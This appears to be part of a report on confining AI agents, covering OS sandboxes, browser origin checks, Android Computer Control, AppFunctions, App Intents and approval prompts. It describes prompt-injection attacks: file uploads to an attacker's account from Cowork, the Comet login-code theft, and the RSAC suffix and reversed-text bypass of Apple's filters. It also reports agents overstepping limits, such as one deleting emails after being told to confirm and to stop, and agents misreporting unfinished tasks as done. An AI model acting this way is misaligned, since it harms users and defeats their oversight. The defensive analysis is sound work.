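1. Before the assistant starts, a launcher (ordinary code) reads the policy and has Windows start the assistant as a restricted process. Every program that the assistant starts later inherits the restrictions.
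2. The model returns a command to save the confirmation in Dinner. A program can't write to the disk by itself, so it asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open the file. The kernel compares the identity of the process with the file's list of permissions and opens it.
3. An injected instruction leads the model to request the doctor's letter. The kernel makes the same comparison and returns "access denied". The model can try again with a Python script or a different tool, but they all have to ask the same kernel.
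4. The assistant connects to lume.example. The operating system mostly deals in numerical addresses, which change and which several sites may share. The sandbox therefore blocks all direct connections and sends traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of the requested site. Lume is on the list, so the proxy connects.
5. An injected instruction tells the assistant to send the guest list to collect.example. The proxy refuses, and Windows blocks any attempt to go around the proxy.

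The model receives each refusal as text and can only respond with more text. It can't edit the policy, because the policy file is outside the folders it may write to.

On Windows, the usual restricted process is an AppContainer, which Microsoft's *Public Preview* (2023) describes as the foundation for isolating ordinary desktop programs. When a program in an AppContainer tries to open a file, Windows allows it only if both the user and the container have permission. A shortcut to the doctor's letter in the Dinner folder doesn't give the assistant access to it, because Windows checks the permissions of the letter itself.

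Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) is Microsoft's tool for writing such policies. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) argues that an agent "cannot be its own security authority" and gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may need to read the live server's configuration file to understand how the site runs, but it might then edit the file as the quickest way to finish, and break the site. If the agent has read-only access to the file, the edit fails regardless of the agent's reasoning, so the restriction protects against mistakes as well as attacks.

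MXC couldn't enforce the whole dinner policy on Windows when the preview came out in June 2026. According to Microsoft's notes, the preview didn't yet support denied folders or filtering by host there. A developer would have had to move the doctor's letter out of the Dinner folder and supply a proxy to filter the sites. On macOS, the preview didn't support proxies. The same policy file could therefore give different protection on different computers.

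### Four kinds of boundary

A restricted process is the lightest of four common boundaries. They differ in how much the agent still shares with its user's computer.

| Boundary | What the agent still shares | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel and, unless the policy blocks it, the user's desktop | Listing every folder and site the task needs |
| Separate account and desktop session | The kernel and anything open to all accounts | A second desktop running beside the user's |
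| Virtual machine | The hardware, and any folders the user connects | Memory and start-up time for another operating system |
| Cloud computer | Only what the user uploads or connects | A fee, network delay, and files on somebody else's computer |

A restricted process starts quickly and suits an agent that runs many short commands. But an agent that operates apps through the screen needs a desktop. If it shares Ines's, it may see her other windows or type into them by mistake. A separate session gives the agent its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) explains that this separation also prevents fake windows on the user's screen and false keystrokes. The session runs under a different user account, so the computer's records can show whether the agent or Ines changed a file.

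Both of these boundaries rely on the same Windows kernel, so a program that exploits a serious kernel bug can escape from either. A virtual machine has its own operating system, separated from the user's by a hypervisor, a much smaller layer of software backed by the processor. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's operating system still has to break through the hypervisor.

Microsoft plans to strengthen MXC's isolation with micro-VMs, which are virtual machines with very small operating systems. One reason it gives is that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. According to MXC's documentation, a micro-VM starts running code in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory. The quick start relies on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows, so on Linux the machine has to boot each time. Even a 100-millisecond start, which hardly matters for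 one booking, would add up for a coding agent that runs thousands of commands, each in a new machine.

Few figures have been published for the other boundaries. For Linux containers on Windows, IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* repeats Microsoft's claim that a new method of reading Windows files is up to twice as fast as the old one. Both methods cross the boundary, so the comparison doesn't measure how much slower either is than ordinary file access.

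An agent can run on a cloud computer instead of the user's machine. Microsoft sells this to companies as Windows 365 for Agents, and a company can delete one of these computers if an attacker takes it over. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, Microsoft offers them because many apps give agents no direct way to connect, so an agent needs a Windows computer to operate those apps. But Ines would have to upload her guest list from her laptop before the agent could use it.

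The table is ordered by how hard each option is to break out of, but the risk also depends on what the assistant can access. A virtual machine connected to all of Ines's documents exposes more than a restricted process that can open only one folder. If the assistant already has permission to read the doctor's letter, an attacker doesn't need to break out to get it.

### Agent accounts and six shared folders

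As a first step, Microsoft announced separate accounts for agents in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025), along with the agent workspace, a contained desktop session in which an agent can work while the user does something else. The first agent to use them was Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in apps as a person would. A preview began rolling out in November to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test early versions of Windows.

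Under the announced principles, an agent starts with few permissions and gets access only to what the user explicitly grants. The preview was less strict. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), turning on the setting let agents read and write files in the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures, and Videos folders. To revoke this access, the user had to turn off the whole feature. Only an administrator could turn it on, but this enabled it for everyone who used the computer.

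In December 2025, Microsoft let users choose whether to always allow each agent access, have it ask every time, or never allow it. This was a clear improvement, but the choice still covered all six folders together. If Ines wanted the agent to save one confirmation in Documents, she also had to give it access to her photos and downloads. In its own principles on the same page, Microsoft calls for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound".

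Sharing the Downloads folder is risky because it often holds files from strangers. A file there could contain a prompt injection, and the agent that reads it would have write access to the user's documents. The agent can also use any program installed for all users and any folder open to all accounts, unless the owner installs programs or shares files differently.

The separate account does keep the agent away from a lot of sensitive material. Browsers usually store logins in the user's profile but outside those six folders, so a browser in the agent's session should start logged out of Ines's accounts. Microsoft also promised to defend the workspace under its normal rules for security boundaries, so it would treat an escape as a flaw to fix.

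The preview had some smaller drawbacks. A computer wouldn't sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and Windows could warn at shutdown that "someone else" was still using the computer.

### What Microsoft has released

MXC, announced in June 2026, lets a developer choose whether to contain a single script, a plug-in or the entire agent, and write one policy for that boundary. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an arrangement where the agent runs in the user's session and only its tool calls and code run in containers. This is convenient, but a flaw in the agent would still expose everything the user can reach.

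Microsoft warned in the early preview that some of its policies allowed too much and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. Four months later, on 7 October, it declared MXC generally available. That suggests Microsoft now considers the tool ready for real use, though an independent attempt to break out would be better evidence of whether it is.

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes in the October release. Enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode blocks the same requests and records them, so a developer can see why a task failed. Permissive mode allows and records them. If the dinner assistant needed a folder for temporary files, for example, the records from either learning or permissive mode would show this before the developer finished the policy. Permissive mode is useful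 for testing, but MXC would not protect an assistant released in that mode. The records are available only for process containers on Windows.

By December 2026, the main parts had reached these stages:

| Feature | Stage |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and agent workspace | Preview for Windows Insiders since November 2025 |
| MXC process, session and Linux containers | Generally available since October 2026 |
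| MXC micro-VMs | Experimental |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available by June 2026 |
| MXC inside those cloud computers | Planned |
| Company control of local agents through Intune | Preview in November 2026 |
| Copilot's "local actions" on files | Announced in November 2026, not yet released |

*Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview in which Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers, can detect an unapproved agent on a computer. The company can then block that computer from accessing company data. The last item in the table, Copilot in Windows, matters more to home users. Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows* reports that Copilot will find, move and rename files on request, for instance to tidy a crowded Downloads folder. The assistant needs broad access to files to do this, so a policy limited to one folder won't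 be enough.

According to Clubic, developers have to add MXC support to each program and decide which tasks to isolate, so it doesn't contain every agent on a Windows computer. Clubic reports that GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and several others support it, and that Claude Code and Perplexity are among those due to follow. A company may have specialists who can check what is isolated, but Ines would mostly have to trust the assistant's maker.

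### OpenClaw with and without containment

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that became popular in early 2026, shows why confinement matters. It runs continuously on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Its gateway receives the messages and passes them to a language model, and its node can run commands on a device. In the usual setup for a single owner, OpenClaw runs its tools directly on the computer with the owner's full permissions.

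Suppose Ines uses OpenClaw in this way, and the stranger's calendar invitation contains an instruction to copy her browser's login cookies, the small files that prove to websites that she has already logged in. OpenClaw can run one command to read the cookies and another to send them to the stranger, who may then be able to use some of her accounts from his own computer without a password. The operating system would not normally block either command, because both are ordinary commands that Ines could run herself.

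Microsoft reported in June that OpenClaw's gateway and node could run inside MXC on Windows, with a companion app to help people set them up. Under the dinner policy, the attempt to read the cookies would fail because they're outside the Dinner folder. If the stranger asked for the guest list, OpenClaw could read it but couldn't send it to his server.

OpenClaw would still have Ines's chat account, because it needs the account to receive her requests. An injected instruction could make it tell her guests that the dinner is on Thursday, or send the guest list to the stranger as a chat message. Containment also does nothing for copies of OpenClaw that people run outside it.

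### Other agents on macOS and Linux

Tools on other systems work similarly. Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, checks a process against a profile loaded at the start. Bubblewrap, a small Linux program, gives a process its own view of the disk, so a folder that the policy omits doesn't appear. MXC uses Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox based on Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. It applies to the commands that Claude Code runs and to any programs those commands start. In the standard configuration, they can write only in the project's folder and connect only to permitted sites, through a proxy. They can read much more of the disk unless the user denies particular folders. An injected command could therefore read a private key in a folder that the user forgot to deny, and the restrictions on the network would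 have to stop it from leaving. (Anthropic also introduced the sandbox to reduce the number of approval prompts, which a later section discusses.)

Codex confines commands with Seatbelt on macOS and with kernel restrictions on Linux. Its usual setting for coding lets commands write in the project's folder and blocks their internet access. Blocking access entirely is safer than allowing a list of permitted sites, and it works well for editing and testing code already on the computer. It wouldn't work for the dinner, because the assistant has to contact Lume.

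Codex also blocks changes to some files inside the project, including the folder where Git, a program that tracks versions of code, keeps its settings. Git can run scripts automatically when a developer saves a new version. If the agent could add such a script, it would run outside the sandbox, with all the developer's permissions, the next time she saved a version. The same problem affects any folder that the agent shares with the user. An agent confined to the Dinner folder could put a harmful program there under the name "Guest list", and the program would run outside the sandbox when Ines opened it.

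Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, uses a stronger boundary. When it launched on macOS in January 2026, it ran commands in a Linux virtual machine connected to the folders the user had chosen, so a harmful command could damage those folders but couldn't directly open the rest of the disk. Google instead gave the agent in Gemini for Mac an isolated window in November 2026. Like the separate desktop on Windows, this window can keep the agent from interfering with the user's other work, but whether it also protects their files depends on what the agent can open from there.

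### Data that leaves through a permitted site

Soon after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed that Cowork's virtual machine could leak files without anyone breaking out of it. The machine could reach only certain sites, but one of them had to be Anthropic's own service, where customers can upload files. PromptArmor hid instructions in a document, along with a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. When the user asked Cowork to work with the document, it uploaded one of the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted site.

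Many useful sites have the same weakness. If Ines permits a file-sharing service, she permits uploads to everyone's folders on it, including the stranger's. The proxy could check which account the assistant uses or inspect the contents of each request. But encryption hides both, so the proxy would need to decrypt the traffic, and somebody would have to write a rule for each service. Permitting fewer sites is simpler, but the assistant will then fail at more tasks.

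Lume's website is also permitted, so the guest list could go there unless something like the FIDES labels described earlier blocked the message.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents a misled agent from copying them, as with the wallet described earlier, but the agent can still misuse the account while it is connected. Clubic reports that Nvidia's OpenShell program adds credential management and tighter network controls to MXC.

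### Agents that use a logged-in browser

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop code on one site from reading the contents of another. (An origin is a site's address together with its connection type, such as https://lume.example.) An agent in the browser can undo this separation because it can read a user's email in one tab and type what it has read into a form in another. The user is probably logged in to both sites. An operating system's sandbox does little to prevent this, because from outside the browser the agent's activity looks like ordinary connections to websites.

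In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated this on Perplexity's Comet. They put instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address in her Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in her Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker who read the reply could have taken over the Perplexity account. Comet needed no password for Gmail because the user was already logged in.

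In December 2025, Google published a design to defend the Gemini agent in Chrome against such attacks. For each task, Chrome keeps one set of sites that the agent may read and a smaller set where it may also click and type. The dinner example would work roughly like this.

1. Ines asks for a table at Lume. The planning model proposes to read a restaurant guide and to use Lume's website.
2. A separate check decides whether these sites are relevant to her request. It doesn't receive text from web pages, so a page can't talk it into adding a site.
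3. Chrome lets the agent read the guide, and both read and operate Lume's site. It withholds content from other origins, even when that content appears inside a permitted page.
4. The planning model proposes an action, such as pressing the button that reserves the table. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares the proposal with Ines's request.
5. If the action doesn't serve the request, the critic vetoes it and the planning model tries something else. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to Ines.

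The critic receives a description of the proposed action but not the unfiltered page, so an instruction hidden on the page can't reach the critic directly. Google took this idea partly from CaMeL. Chrome also asks the user to confirm some important actions, including purchases, and can fill in a saved password without showing it to the model.

These limits would make the attack on Comet much harder. A request to summarise a Reddit page gives the agent no reason to read Gmail or post a reply, so either the check on sites or the critic could stop the attack. The design may also help with the fake cookie notice from the previous section. Advertisements often come from a different origin than the surrounding page, in which case Chrome can hide them from the model. An advertisement served from the site's own origin would still get through.

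The limits are weaker when the task involves several sites. If Ines asks the agent to find Lume's old confirmation in her email and book the same table again, it has to read her email and type on Lume's site. The two sets don't prevent it from copying an unrelated message into the booking form. The critic might notice, depending on how much the description reveals about the text the agent is about to type. If the description also includes words from the page, an attacker may be able to influence the critic after all.

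An origin can also be too broad a unit. The harmful Reddit comment had the same origin as the discussion the user wanted summarised. Large services host documents and forms from millions of people at a single address, so permission to use Ines's document there may also cover strangers' documents.

Even on Lume's website, the agent can do whatever Ines's login allows. It could cancel another booking or change her saved card, and limiting which sites it can visit wouldn't prevent this. The critic should veto both actions, but it's a language model and can make mistakes. Ines could give the agent a separate Lume account with no other bookings and no saved card, so it would have less to misuse. She would have to do the same for every service the agent uses, and her email would still be hard to replace in this way.

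## Confining assistants that operate phone apps

Phones separate programs more strictly than most personal computers do. Android runs each app under its own system account with its own private storage, and iPhones confine apps in a similar way. This separation, called an app sandbox, stops a torch app on Ines's phone from opening her banking app's files, reading its screen or pressing its buttons.

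The app sandbox also blocks actions that an assistant needs to take. To arrange the dinner, the assistant has to check the calendar app, reserve a table in the booking platform's app, and perhaps tell the guests in a messaging app. An ordinary app can't do any of this without help from the operating system or from the other apps.

*The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) presents two ways for assistants to work across Android apps. In screen automation, the assistant reads an app's screen and imitates taps and typing. The other way is through structured app actions, which are functions that an app declares for assistants to call, such as "send message".

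### Borrowing the accessibility features

Some phone assistants first got around the sandbox through accessibility services, which let a program read the screen and tap for people who can't easily do so themselves. Google warns in its Android developer documentation that malicious apps exploit the same features to steal passwords and press buttons. Android 16 lets app makers add a protection against this with one line of code.

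*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a Chinese think tank's study of six smartphones with AI agents. The agents turned on accessibility permissions that let them read everything on the screen, including bank card passwords and chats, and they operated apps without notifying the user. Some phones switched these permissions off after the task, but others left them on after ordering a ride. If Ines's phone left them on, an assistant she had allowed to book one dinner could still read her banking app the next day.

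### An Android Computer Control session

Computer Control, Android's system for screen automation, limits the assistant to particular apps and a particular session. Based on Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, the dinner would go like this.

1. The assistant requests a session and names the apps it wants to operate, at most six. Android accepts this only from an assistant that came preinstalled on the phone and has a privileged permission. (A later section looks at who decides which assistants get such access.)
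2. Android shows Ines a dialog asking whether the assistant may operate those apps.
3. If she agrees, Android opens the booking app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software. Ines can keep using her own screen.
4. The assistant takes a screenshot, and its model chooses a tap, a swipe or some text to enter. Android passes this to the app as if a person had done it. The assistant takes another screenshot and repeats the process until it has found a table.
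5. The assistant hands control to Ines so she can check the booking and pay the deposit. She can also take over earlier.

In March 2026, the developer utzcoz published an analysis of the Android source code behind this system. The dialog lets the user allow once, always allow, or refuse. It ignores taps while another window covers it, so a malicious app can't hide the question under a harmless-looking button.

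In the strict version of the rules, the virtual display opens only the apps named in the request. It never opens Android's own permission screens, so a misled assistant can't use the session to grant itself more access. The code also prevents a session from starting while the phone is locked, but Android Authority (2026) found text in a system app suggesting that Google is preparing screen control for locked phones.

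An injected instruction therefore can't make the assistant open other apps through a session for the booking app. But the assistant may have other tools outside the session, and Computer Control doesn't restrict those.

Screen automation is also slow. In the code that utzcoz examined, Android waits two seconds after a tap or text entry before signalling to the assistant that the screen has settled, and three seconds after opening an app. An assistant that waits for this signal each time would take 25 seconds to open the booking app, tap ten times and enter one piece of text, not counting the model's processing time. These timings are marked as temporary in the code.

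Gemini's screen automation is a test feature. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, it works on Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones in the US and on Galaxy S26 phones in Korea. It covers selected apps for rides, food and groceries, so it can order a pizza but isn't yet meant for booking a restaurant table.

Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control when an app requires a password, payment details or the final step of a purchase. Google says either the assistant or the user starts the handover, so a model that doesn't recognise a payment button might press it. Google warns that injected text could make Gemini place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address, and calls monitoring the task the most important protection. Monitoring takes away part of the benefit, since Ines delegated the booking so that she could do something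 else.

### What the assistant sees inside a permitted app

Ines's permission covers a whole app. The booking app is already logged in to her account, so its screens may show her past reservations, her home address and the last digits of her bank card. The assistant needs only the free tables for Friday, but its screenshots include whatever else the app displays. (A later section discusses where those screenshots go.)

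A messaging app exposes more. Suppose Ines also wants the assistant to message her guests the time. The app may open on a list of chats showing the latest message from everyone who has written to her. Those people haven't agreed to let the assistant read their messages, and any of them could have sent a prompt injection.

An assistant with permission to automate an app under Computer Control may both read the app and tap in it, whereas Chrome's agent has read-only access to some sites. If Ines permits the messaging app and the booking app in one session, the assistant can copy a private message into the booking app's special requests field. The six-app limit reduces the number of possible sources and destinations for data but doesn't control how data moves between them.

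### Functions that Android apps declare

With AppFunctions, Android's system for structured app actions, the assistant doesn't need to see the app's screen. Suppose the booking platform declares this function, shown here in simplified form:

```
/** Reserves a table at a restaurant and returns the booking. */
bookTable(restaurant, date, time, guests): Booking
```

Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* explains how an assistant would use it.

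1. When the platform's developers build the app, a software library lists its declared functions in a file.
2. Android reads the file and adds the functions to an index on the phone.
3. The assistant searches the index and receives the function's description and the values it requires.
4. The model selects `bookTable` and fills in Lume, Friday, 20:00 and four guests.
5. Android passes the call to the app. The app's own code makes the booking and returns the result.

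Before step 5, according to utzcoz, Android checks the caller's identity and permission, any employer restrictions, and whether the function is switched on. It keeps a record of each call for seven days.

Only authorised system assistants may discover and call other apps' functions. If the torch app tried to call `bookTable`, Android would block the call. The system works on Android 16 and later, but making functions available to Gemini is still in developer preview. Until Google publishes the platform's connection, only registered testers can use it, so Ines may have to wait even if the developers have finished their work.

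McCullough reports that Gemini can already use functions for calendars, notes and tasks on phones from several manufacturers. On the Galaxy S26, when a user asks for pictures of her cat, Gemini uses a function to get them from Samsung's Gallery app.

Android authenticates the assistant, but the fields that identify the caller to the booking app will be blank from the release code-named Cinnamon Bun onwards, according to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*. Google wants functions to behave the same way for every caller. This makes it harder for an app to favour one company's assistant, but it also prevents the booking app's developer from applying stricter rules to an assistant they distrust. The developer has to rely on Android's choice of authorised callers or switch the function off for all of them.

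A structured action reveals less than a screen, but it can still return too much. In an example from Google's documentation, an assistant searches a user's email for a recipe and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. The search returns text that other people wrote, which may contain a prompt injection. The model also reads the function's description, so a malicious app could hide an instruction there, as a malicious agent can in its Agent Card.

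### Apple's App Intents

Apple's equivalent is App Intents. An app's developer defines an action, called an intent, and can base it on a schema, which is Apple's standard description of a common action such as deleting photos. Siri can then use the intent as a tool. Shortcuts, Apple's app for combining actions, and the phone's search can also use intents.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a session from its June 2026 developer conference, describes how the system decides whether to ask the user before running an intent. Each schema has a built-in risk rating based on what the action does. Deleting photos is high-risk, for example. The system combines this rating with the current situation, including what the model has read, and asks for confirmation if the total risk is high. If the user refuses, the intent doesn't run. (A later section looks at how well people handle such questions.)

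The situation matters because a seemingly harmless action can store an attack for a later conversation. In Apple's example, an injected instruction could make Siri create a timer with another instruction in its label. When the user later asks for a list of her timers, the model reads the label and may follow the instruction.

**Actions on a locked phone.** Siri also works from the lock screen, which is handy while cooking but creates a different risk, because anyone who picks up the phone can give Siri a command without needing a prompt injection. For example, if Ines leaves her phone on the table at Lume, someone could pick it up and ask Siri to delete her photos.

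Each intent has an authentication policy that determines whether the phone must be unlocked before it runs. For a custom action, the developer sets the policy. An intent based on a schema starts with Apple's default, which depends on how sensitive the action and its data are. The developer can make this policy stricter but not weaker. If photo deletion requires an unlocked phone and the developer tries to allow it on a locked one, the software won't build, and an error message gives the minimum policy allowed.

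This rule protects users from careless developers as well as thieves. A developer can't remove Apple's minimum from a standard action to reduce interruptions, though she has more freedom with a custom one. Once Ines has unlocked her phone, the policy doesn't protect her from the stranger's calendar invitation.

### Protections that always run and protections that usually work

In the same session, Apple distinguishes deterministic protections from probabilistic ones. A deterministic protection is ordinary code that applies a rule every time its conditions are met. A probabilistic protection makes a bad result less likely but may fail against well-chosen text.

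Suppose the booking platform builds its own agent with Apple's Foundation Models framework, which gives apps access to a language model. The developers can add a check that runs after the model requests a tool but before the tool runs. If the tool is `pay_deposit`, the check shows Ines a confirmation prompt. If she declines, the code returns an error and the payment never starts, regardless of what the model has read.

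Spotlighting is a probabilistic defense. Even if the platform's code tags restaurant reviews as untrusted every time, the model may still follow instructions in them. Nasr and colleagues' attacks usually defeated this defense.

Apple recommends starting with deterministic protections and adding probabilistic ones. That order makes sense, but a deterministic check catches only what its rule covers. For example, code that removes card numbers from text before it reaches the model will miss a number in an unfamiliar format. A confirmation also depends on Ines noticing that the assistant has chosen Thursday.

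That mistake is what Apple calls data poisoning, in which an attacker changes the details of an action the user wanted. In action poisoning, the attacker changes the action itself, for example from making a booking to deleting photos. Limiting the assistant to a few structured actions helps more against action poisoning than against data poisoning, because `bookTable` accepts any valid date, even if it isn't the one the user wanted.

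### Comparing the two routes

The main differences for an app like the booking platform's are these:

| | Screen automation | Structured app actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Potentially any installed app, without changes | Only apps whose developers declare functions |
| Precision | The model has to recognise buttons and fields | The app names each action and the values it needs |
| Data exposed | Everything on the screens the assistant opens | What the function returns |
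| App maker's control | Little, since the app needs no changes | The maker chooses which actions to offer |
| What the user can watch | Each tap, in a live view | Usually only the result |

The main argument for screen automation is that it lets assistants work with more services. Few restaurants, for example, will write special functions for assistants at first, but many already have an app or use a platform that has one. Google still prefers structured connections, so Gemini uses screen automation only when it can't connect to an app that way.

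An assistant should make fewer mistakes with structured actions, because it can send the app the number 4 for four guests instead of pressing a plus sign three times. A redesigned booking screen can also confuse an assistant that relies on screenshots, while the `bookTable` function can stay the same. But the developers have to choose the right functions. If they offer one for making bookings and none for cancelling them, the assistant can't cancel Friday's table for Ines, and an attacker can't make it cancel the table either.

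The user loses some oversight with structured actions because the user can't see them run. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* promises a history in Android's privacy settings showing which assistants were active and which apps they used in the past 24 hours. Ines would be able to see there that her assistant had used the messaging app, but not what it wrote.

Google's help page lists possible failures of Gemini's screen automation, such as pressing the wrong button, ordering the wrong quantity, and reporting an unfinished task as done, but it doesn't give a success rate. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, gives a rough idea of progress. When Google researchers released it in 2024, their best agent completed about 31% of the tasks, compared with 80% for people. In September 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported 73% for one of its models. The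 tasks involve no attacker and no real purchases, so the scores don't show how safely an agent would handle Ines's deposit.

### What the attack on Apple's model showed

The 76% success rate against Apple's built-in AI, mentioned in the first section, comes from a test of the small language model that runs on Apple devices. Apps can call this model through the operating system. According to RSAC's *Rotten Apples*, Apple appears to filter the model's input and output, and the researchers combined two tricks to get past both the filters and the model's own safeguards.

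The first trick was to place a string of apparent gibberish before and after an instruction. The researchers used an optimisation program to find a string that makes the model follow the instruction and ignore its original task. The same string works with different instructions, so an attacker doesn't have to repeat the search for each one.

The second trick was to write the forbidden text backwards and add a Unicode character that makes text display from right to left. (Unicode is the standard for representing the world's writing systems on computers.) The filters received only meaningless reversed words, but the user's screen displayed the original sentence.

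For each of 100 tests, the researchers randomly combined an ordinary task, such as correcting spelling, with a Wikipedia paragraph and an offensive sentence. They hid an attack in the paragraph to make the model produce the sentence, which it did in 76 tests.

The test therefore shows that an attacker could control the model's text, but not that the model deleted a file, sent a message or made a payment. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* argues that an attacker might have reached health data or family videos through apps that use the model. This is plausible, because an app may turn the model's text into actions, but the researchers didn't test it. daily.dev's *Security reserchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing* claims the researchers confirmed that the method could create or change contacts, but RSAC's two posts describe no such test.

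The study also didn't test Siri's confirmations or the authentication policies of App Intents, which could stop an action even after an attacker has taken control of the model's output. But triggering an action may be easier than what the study attempted. The researchers needed the backwards text because their sentences were offensive, whereas a filter for harmful language would have no obvious reason to block an instruction such as "move the dinner to Thursday".

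RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and one million people used apps that could expose them to the attack. The range is wide because the researchers estimated users from the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. They reported the attack to Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 in March 2026. RSAC had seen no real uses of the attack, and it hasn't published the attack's success rate against the updated systems.

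### The Doubao phone

The most ambitious attempt at screen automation ran into resistance from other apps. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into its operating system. It was a limited release for developers and people in the industry. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the assistant could compare products across shopping apps and book restaurants, and that the phone sold out immediately at 3,499 yuan (about 500 dollars).

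According to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, the phone gave Doubao the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which Android phone makers usually reserve for their own system components. The permission let the assistant send taps and typing to other apps as if they came from the user.

Some users soon couldn't log in to WeChat, the messaging and payment app that much of daily life in China depends on. WeChat said it had taken no specific action and suggested that the assistant had triggered its existing security checks. Restrictions spread to the shopping app Taobao, the payment app Alipay, some banking apps and the game Honor of Kings. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) reports that ByteDance then limited what the assistant could do in financial apps, games and apps that give rewards.

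The banks had good reason to object because, as Sacks writes, they couldn't distinguish the assistant's actions from the user's. The same problem arises when an assistant logs in with Ines's password. Fraud checks may look for unusual behaviour, and an assistant that taps through an app for its owner can look just like malware. Users also worried after a widely shared video showed a bank balance from the phone appearing on other devices logged in to Doubao.

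The app companies also had commercial reasons to block ByteDance's assistant, Doubao. If Doubao chooses where to shop, its users see fewer advertisements and have less reason to open Taobao. Sacks quotes a Beijing professor who compared the phone to someone taking a bite out of another person's cake. The commercial motive is hard to separate from the security one, because blocking the assistant protects both the app's business and its customers' accounts. Weeks before the launch, WeChat users reported that WeChat's owner, Tencent, seemed to have blocked another assistant, Huawei's, from starting calls.

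ByteDance took a more cautious approach in 2026. In August, TMTPost's *微信、支付宝会给豆包手机“开门”吗？* reported that the second Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, would no longer "force its way" into apps. The phone received Chinese network approval on 1 September, according to TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026).

ByteDance launched the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September. Ma (2026), in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, reports that the assistant's ability to operate the phone is still a test feature and combines simulated taps with "supported tools". It therefore uses the same two methods as Android. In one of ByteDance's examples, a user asks for a car to the office, and the assistant confirms the address, chooses a type of car and orders it.

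Asking permission didn't immediately give the assistant access to the largest apps. Four days after the launch, Hsiao (2026) reported in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission* that the "app wall" was still in place. Google may have avoided a similar conflict by starting with a short list of apps, although Computer Control doesn't technically require any change to them. If a user in Ines's position in China plans the dinner with her friends on WeChat, an assistant without access to WeChat can't look up which evening they chose.

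## Asking the user to approve actions

Even a tightly confined assistant has to be able to pay Lume, and a sandbox has no way of knowing whether Ines wants this particular payment. The usual solution is to ask her. An assistant can do this at several points, and each leaves something unchecked:

| When the user approves | What she decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Once per app | Whether the assistant may use the booking app | Any action in that app, perhaps weeks later |
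| Once per task | Whether the plan looks right | Terms that come up later, such as a different day |
| Before each risky action | Whether to make one payment or send one message | Harmful actions that nobody classed as risky |
| By taking over the screen | The last step, in the app itself | Everything the assistant did before the handover |

Gemini's screen automation uses all four. The user can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow", and she may have to confirm a plan before the task starts. In addition to the handovers described earlier, Gemini "aims to" ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address. Google also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. (A later section covers the regulatory dispute over relying on consent.)

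Permission can be hard to withdraw once a user has given it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no setting in Claude Cowork for withdrawing access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened.

### What makes an approval trustworthy

User approval is dependable only if ordinary code holds the action back until the user answers, because an assistant may ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting emails from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

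Commercial products don't always ask for approval. The Claude chatbot has a "Needs approval" setting, but in one of Michael and Roesner's tests it created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. A draft does little harm, but users could rule out such automatic approvals only by blocking the tool completely. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, offered no approval settings.

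The system should also draw the dialog itself. Suppose a misled assistant is about to send 400 euros to a stranger. If its model writes the question, Ines might see only "Confirm your dinner booking?" The system should take the details from the payment that is about to run:

```
Pay 40.00 EUR
To:  lume.example
For: table for 4, Friday 20:00
```

Once Ines agrees, the code has to make exactly this payment, or the assistant could change the amount. AP2's signed mandates, described earlier, enforce this for payments. Without the last line of the dialog, Ines couldn't notice that the assistant had chosen Thursday.

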